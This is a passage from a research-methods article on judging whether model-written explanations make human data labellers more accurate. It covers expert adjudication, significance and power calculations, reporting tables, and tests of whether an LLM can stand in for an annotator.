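Experts still need to check a sample of the undisputed items, both to hide the disputed ones among them and to find errors that annotators shared from the start. If they check 100 randomly chosen items on which annotators agreed and find no mistakes, the true error rate among such items is probably below 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Every group of items should have more than a negligible chance of selection. In Koomullil's simulations, confidence intervals were too narrow when a review plan concentrated on the texts that seemed most informative and nearly ignored others. Giving every text a minimum chance of selection improved the intervals.

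### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree on the same items that divided the annotators. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people with legal training decided whether French courts had applied an article of law without citing it. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 cases, and a third person settled each one. The paper treats many of these as cases where the law is unclear, so the label can remain uncertain even after the third person's decision.

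How a study resolves disagreements among experts can change its results. In *TenetBench* (2026), one share calculated from the experts' labels was 13.6% when an adjudicator's decision counted, 18.9% when the majority decided and the adjudicator only broke ties, and 21.3% when every label counted separately.

When experts disagree, researchers should repeat the analysis with each expert's labels. Koomullil did this for the total value of research grants and found that the choice of reader changed the estimate by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. If explanations improve accuracy by every expert's standard, the conclusion holds despite the disagreement.

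Some items may stay unresolved. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how models justify decisions under rules, had three senior legal professionals review 720 responses. The 104 initially labelled "unknown" were independently reviewed again, and the original labels stayed on record. If a second review still leaves items undecided, researchers can calculate the result twice, counting those items first as wrong and then as right. Suppose annotators settle 85 disputes, and experts judge 50 of the new labels right, 25 wrong and 10 undecidable. Then q, the share settled correctly, is between 50/85 = 59% and 60/85 = 71%.

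Mistakes in the gold standard also make explanations look less helpful or less harmful than they are. With two labels and experts who are right on a share e of the disputed items, the q that researchers observe is

½ + (q − ½)(2e − 1).

If q is really 0.65 and the experts are right 90% of the time, q will appear to be 0.62, assuming the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the explanation. If the experts tend to misread the same sentences as the model, the explanations will look better than they are.

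### Testing the changes

McNemar's test suits this design because it uses only the labels whose correctness changed. If a labels go from wrong to right and b go from right to wrong, the test statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For 40 good changes and 14 bad ones, it is 26² / 54 = 12.5, which is strong evidence of improvement. With 54 changes in total, at least 35 have to be good for a significant result.

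If one annotator changes her label on each settled dispute, the test asks whether q differs from ½. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given q, a study needs about

n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − ½)²

settled disputes. For q = 0.65 this is (0.98 + 0.40)² / 0.15² ≈ 85. If annotators settle disputes at the rate in the example, 54 per 500 items, that takes about 790 items.

| True q | Settled disputes needed | Items needed at 54 per 500 |
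|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 783 | about 7,250 |
| 0.60 | 194 | about 1,800 |
| 0.65 | 85 | about 790 |
| 0.70 | 47 | about 435 |
| 0.80 | 20 | about 185 |

(An exact version of the test, which is better for small numbers, needs about 90 disputes instead of 85.)

The number of items a study needs depends on how often annotators change their labels. If they revise 0.74% of labels, as Sudheendra and Srivastava report for sentiment, getting 85 changes would take about 11,500 labels, or 5,700 utterances with two annotators each.

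A q above 0.5 shows that the labels improved, but a second look without explanations might have improved them just as much. A study needs about 170 settled disputes in each group to distinguish a q of 0.65 with explanations from 0.5 without them. The groups will also differ in how many disputes they settle, so researchers should compare both q and the net gain per item.

These calculations treat every change as separate evidence, although changes by the same person are related. A trusting annotator will follow good and bad explanations alike. If each annotator contributes m changes and the correlation between the outcomes of one person's changes is ρ, then n changes are worth only

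n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.05, 85 changes from 20 annotators are worth about 73. With only two annotators, the value can never exceed 2/0.05 = 40, so no number of items would be enough. Even the four in the Minnesota experiment could not get past 80. Many annotators with a few dozen items each are therefore better than a few annotators with hundreds.

A mixed-effects regression can account for differences in how accurate people tend to be while estimating the effect of the explanations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* uses one to compare types of explanation with a no-AI condition. The analysis also needs to account for differences between items, because when the same text misleads two people, their errors are not independent. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole texts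 10,000 times, which keeps all labels for a text together.

### The cheapest useful version

A study that only tests whether labels got better can leave out the irrelevant-text and bare-label conditions. It still needs unassisted labels, one group with explanations and one without, and blind adjudication. It can save time by repeating only the disputed items and an equal number of undisputed ones.

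Suppose pairs of annotators label 1,580 items, with a different set for each pair, and disagree on 12% of them. Half the pairs then review their labels with explanations and half without. Each group has about 95 disputed items, and the group with explanations should settle about 85 of them if it behaves like the annotators in the example. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per label unaided and 78 seconds with text suggestions. At those speeds, and with two minutes for each expert judgement, the work would take about 78 hours.

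| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1,580 items × 2 annotators × 54 seconds | 47 |
| Second pass with explanations | 190 items × 2 annotators × 78 seconds | 8 |
| Second pass without explanations | 190 items × 2 annotators × 54 seconds | 6 |
| Blind adjudication | 250 items × 2 experts × 2 minutes | 17 |

The first pass takes most of the time, and a labelling project would have to pay for it anyway. Giving the two annotators different explanations on half the items would add almost nothing to the cost. The study could detect a q of about 0.65 in the group with explanations, but a difference in q between the two groups would have to be larger to be detected. The study also could not show whether annotators had followed the reasons in an explanation or a label they inferred from it.

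Researchers who already have labels from before and after the explanations can run a check that takes even less work. At the reported revision rate, the four annotators in the Minnesota experiment changed about 15 of their 2,000 sentiment labels. Two experts could each judge those utterances, mixed with 15 others, in an hour. If at least 12 of the 15 changes went from wrong to right and the rest went the other way, the result would be statistically significant. It could not show how many of the changes the annotators would have made on a second look without the explanations.

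## What should a labelling study report?

A study that keeps its unassisted labels and has experts adjudicate the changes can report its main results in one table.

| What to report | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement and kappa in each pass, with confidence intervals | How much more alike the labels became |
| How often each label occurs in each pass | Whether a different mix of labels moved kappa, and whether annotators drifted towards one label |
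| Agreement with the model's own label in each pass | Whether annotators moved towards the model |
| The model's accuracy on all items and on disputed items | Whether moving towards the model was likely to help |
| Annotators' accuracy in each pass, and the origin of the gold standard | Whether the labels got better, and by whose judgement |
| Number of labels that went from wrong to right, right to wrong and wrong to wrong | How much good and harm lie behind the net change |
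| The same counts for disputed and undisputed items | Whether annotators settled disagreements or gave up labels they had shared |
| Items on which annotators share a wrong label, in each pass | How many errors a later check of disagreements would miss |

The same people should label the same items in both passes. In the revision study by Tao and colleagues, the second pass had roughly twice as many labels per item as the first. One of their measures is the share of items on which a strict majority agrees, and that share can change just because each item has more labels.

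Wrong-to-wrong changes are easy to overlook because they don't affect accuracy. Suppose one annotator labels a neutral sentence "positive" and another labels it "negative". If the second switches to "positive", agreement rises but both are still wrong. Some ways of calculating agreement hide these changes. For a task with free-form answers about time, Tao and colleagues reduced each answer to "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown" before computing alpha, so two people who gave different wrong answers counted as agreeing.

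A study should report counts as well as percentages, because readers can check counts against each other. The revision rates in ReasonScaffold do not fit its kappas, and the number of revised labels and the frequency of each label would probably show why. Sudheendra and Srivastava also write that they tracked how many items were disputed at first, how many of these reached agreement and how many did not. They do not publish those three counts, which would have taken one line.

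### Two studies with the same kappa

Imagine two studies, A and B, that use the 500 sentences from the earlier example and start with the same first-pass labels. In both, the two annotators settle 54 of their 60 disputes, always on the label the model favoured. The model is right on 40 of those 54 sentences in study A and on 14 in study B.

| | First pass, both studies | Second pass, study A | Second pass, study B |
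|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 88.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.976 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.976 (0.95 to 0.99) |
| Share of labels that are "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with the model's label | 91.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Labels revised | | 54 of 1,000 | 54 of 1,000 |
| Model's accuracy, all items | | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| Model's accuracy, disputed items | | 44 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
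| Annotators' accuracy | 88.0% | 90.6% | 85.4% |
| Change in accuracy (95% interval) | | +2.6 points (1.2 to 4.0) | −2.6 points (−4.0 to −1.2) |
| Disputed items: wrong to right | | 40 | 14 |
| Disputed items: right to wrong | | 14 | 40 |
| Undisputed items: labels changed | | 0 | 0 |
| Items on which both annotators are wrong | 30 | 44 | 70 |

(There is no wrong-to-wrong row because such changes need at least three labels.)

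The first five rows are identical in the two studies. The model's overall accuracy differs by less than six points, and a researcher might consider either figure good enough. But on the disputed items, the model is right 73% of the time in study A and 27% in study B.

Even in study A, annotators share 14 more errors than before, which an expert who sees only the disagreements would miss.

Researchers should calculate an interval for the rise in kappa directly instead of comparing the two intervals in the table, because the same items appear in both passes. They can resample the items many times, keeping all of an item's labels together. Here the rise is 0.216, with an interval of about 0.16 to 0.27. These intervals only cover uncertainty about the items. Two annotators provide little evidence about how others would respond to the explanations.

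### Wording the claims

The table below gives a sentence that each combination of results would support.

| Result | What the study may claim |
|---|---|
| Agreement and accuracy rose (study A) | "After reading the explanations, annotators agreed more often and were 2.6 points more accurate against expert labels. They also shared more errors (44 items, up from 30)." |
| Agreement rose and accuracy fell (study B) | "Annotators agreed more often but were 2.6 points less accurate. They settled most of their disputes on the wrong label." |
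| Agreement rose and accuracy stayed about the same | "Annotators agreed more often. We found no change in accuracy (95% interval −1.4 to +1.4 points)." |
| Accuracy rose and agreement did not | "Annotators were more accurate but agreed no more often than before." |
| Agreement rose and nobody measured accuracy | "Annotators who read the same explanations labelled more alike. We do not know whether their labels were more correct." |

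The third row shows the interval the study would get if annotators settled 27 of the 54 disputes correctly. The interval matters because "no significant change" could also describe a study too small to detect a ten-point change.

All of these sentences describe what happened after annotators read the explanations. To write that the explanations *made* annotators more accurate, researchers need a comparison group that relabelled without explanations. They should also name the standard they used to judge accuracy, since "more accurate" could mean closer to what the writers meant, to a codebook or to the labels of one panel of experts.

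### Studies without a gold standard

Without a gold standard, researchers could fill in only the table's first five rows and the row for label changes on undisputed items. These rows are the same for studies A and B, so they could not tell the two studies apart. They could still report three things.

The researchers could report that annotators converged and that they moved towards the model. The evidence for the second claim would be strong. With only two possible labels, one annotator in each dispute already has the model's label. If the revisions had nothing to do with the model, about 27 of the 54 would have been to its label, but all 54 were. This shows that the model influenced annotators, but not that the influence was harmful, because annotators in study A had good reason to follow the model.

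Finally, researchers could report how the share of each label changed. If "positive" rose from 50% to 58% of labels and the model favours "positive", anyone using the dataset to estimate customer satisfaction should know. But explanations can also change labels without changing the shares. Annotators in both studies changed 54 labels, and the share of "positive" stayed at 50%. When a task asks for people's own opinions, researchers should compare the distribution of labels for each item.

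The revision rate also limits how much accuracy can have changed, in this case to 5.4 points in either direction.

A study that measured agreement but not correctness should avoid words like "quality", "improved" and "clarified", which imply that the new labels are better. For the Minnesota sentiment task, a fair summary would be: "Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 after annotators read the same model-written explanations. We did not measure correctness or compare the revised labels with the model's."

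### Releasing the unassisted labels

Researchers should publish the first-pass labels along with the final ones, because nobody can reconstruct them once the annotators have read the explanations. With the first-pass labels, other researchers can have experts adjudicate the changes years later, test the result against a different standard or study the disagreements that the explanations removed.

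The release should include each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, the explanation she read, the model's own label, its name and version, and the instructions it received. Many datasets leave out even the identifiers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 datasets to study whether models can replace annotators, and in seven of them nobody can tell which labels came from the same person.

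Researchers also need the unassisted labels to test models. In study B, the model matches 96.4% of the second-pass labels but is right on only 84.2% of the sentences, so using those labels as an answer key would overstate its accuracy by about 12 points. The first-pass labels also overstate its accuracy, at 91.0%, because the annotators and the model already share some errors, but the explanations add another 5.4 points. Assisted labels can also inflate the scores of related models, as happened with Llama 3.1 on labels that GPT-4 had influenced.

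A project that can't label every item twice can set aside a random sample of items that annotators label without help, and use only those items for testing. The assisted labels may still be useful for training if a check against a gold standard shows they are accurate enough.

### What existing guidelines cover

Medical researchers have had a checklist for agreement studies since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Most of its 15 items concern methods and the interpretation of results, according to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. The checklist asks researchers to describe the raters, report the number of raters and cases, and explain how they chose both. The same article warns that a test set can be biased if it contains only high-quality cases. In a labelling study, using only clear sentences would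 give explanations little chance to change the labels, while using only contentious ones would exaggerate how often explanations matter.

Researchers often measure agreement as a by-product of a larger project, and may then find they have too little data. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* therefore recommends settling basic questions before a study starts, such as who the raters represent and how to analyse the results. The advice also applies to labelling, where most agreement studies are part of building a dataset.

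Health researchers distinguish agreement from reliability, though the word "agreement" is often used for both. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines agreement as how far ratings are identical, and reliability as how well a measurement distinguishes between the people or objects measured. Percent agreement measures agreement. Kappa is closer to a measure of reliability, so it can be near zero when almost every item has the same label, even if percent agreement is high. A study should report both percent agreement and kappa, along with the label frequencies that explain the gap between them.

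GRRAS covers reliability and agreement, so a study can follow it and still not measure correctness. It is most useful here for questions about how people produced their ratings. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for a review of medical studies, turns GRRAS into a quality checklist that covers whether ratings were independent, when raters made them and how researchers handled missing data. A reviewer using this checklist would have to ask whether two annotators who read the same explanation still count as independent.

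Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) conducted the broadest survey of practice for language datasets, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. They examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. They judged quality management to be subpar in 30% of the papers they assessed. Papers often gave an agreement figure without interpreting it, and many used samples too small to support a conclusion. They found no existing checklist for quality management as a whole, and suggested that the medical guidelines might need adapting.

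Because high agreement does not guarantee good labels, Klie and colleagues strongly recommend inspecting part of the finished dataset and reporting an error rate. This would catch errors that annotators share, provided that the inspectors haven't read the same explanations. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that even well-known datasets have wrong labels, affecting 6.1% of the test items in CoNLL-2003 (names in news text) and 23.9% of those in TACRED (relations between people and organisations).

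An inspection of the labels on which annotators agreed has to cover enough items to estimate their error rate precisely. In study A, 8.9% of these labels are wrong, compared with 14.2% in study B. If an inspector checks 100 such items and finds nine errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 5% to 16%, which includes both figures. Measuring what the explanations changed also requires the first-pass labels, not just the final ones.

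### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Two recent proposals address the related question of whether a model's labels are good enough to use instead of a person's. Researchers often answer this informally by comparing agreement rates. For example, Ríos-García and colleagues report that experts agreed with their model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%, and conclude that the model's labels are comparable in quality to the experts'. But these experts were checking the model's labels. If two experts each reject 4.3% of the labels and never reject the same one, they disagree with each other on 8.6%. They would therefore agree more with the model than with each other even if all their objections were right.

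Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal comparison for cases where no gold standard exists. It needs at least three annotators, and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the left-out annotator's label.
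3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

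Suppose two annotators and the model call a sentence positive, and a third annotator calls it negative. The model beats the third annotator because the other two annotators share the model's label. It ties with each of those two.

In experiments with six models, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. Whether a model passes depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues analysed four models and found that nearly all passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They ask researchers to justify their choice and to report the annotators' training, their agreement with each other and the model's winning rate. When annotators work with explanations, researchers should also report which labels the test used.

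The method rewards agreement with the group, whether or not the group is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. The method can also give odd results when one label is much more common than the others. On SummEval, a dataset of ratings of machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed for consistency, although its ratings across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for such data.

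Omar and colleagues propose a successor, AltRA-Test, which does not need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

α(with model) + 0.1 × (1 − α(humans only)) > α(humans only).

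If alpha among the humans is 0.60, for example, the allowance is 0.04, so alpha with the model must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha among the humans is at least 0.2, because a model that labels at random can pass when human agreement is close to zero.

The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With each model's best prompting technique, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed the agreement test. One image dataset also had gold labels, and people were 94% accurate on it. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy on that dataset: eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting technique that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

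Omar and colleagues also simulated what happens when people and the model share a bias. For each item, they picked one wrong label as a distractor. A simulated annotator who made an error chose the distractor half the time. The next table shows how often a model passed, depending on whether it made errors more or less often than the simulated people.

| | AltRA-Test: worse model | AltRA-Test: better model | Original test: worse model | Original test: better model |
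|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and model share the bias | 2% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| Only people have the bias | 2% | 91% | 18% | 90% |

AltRA-Test rarely accepted a worse model in either case. When only people had the bias, it sometimes rejected a better model, because that model did not repeat their errors.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because a misleading explanation can lead all the annotators to mislabel the same item, which seldom happened in the simulation. The bias affected which wrong label a simulated annotator chose, but not whether she made an error, and each annotator erred independently of the others.

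Suppose 80 of 100 items are easy, and the annotators and the model all label them correctly. Each of the other 20 contains a misleading cue. Each annotator independently mislabels these items 80% of the time, and the model always does. The annotators are right on 84% of items and the model on 80%. But two annotators agree on 93.6% of items, while an annotator and the model agree on 96%. If there are two equally common labels, replacing an annotator with the model raises alpha, and with enough items the model will pass the test despite being less accurate than the annotators it replaces. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

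The problem is worst if the annotators have read the model's explanations. If two annotators choosing between two labels each follow the explanation on 98% of items and depart from it independently on the rest, they agree with each other about 96% of the time and with the model 98% of the time, so the model raises agreement however inaccurate it is. Both tests should therefore use labels from people who have not seen the model's output.
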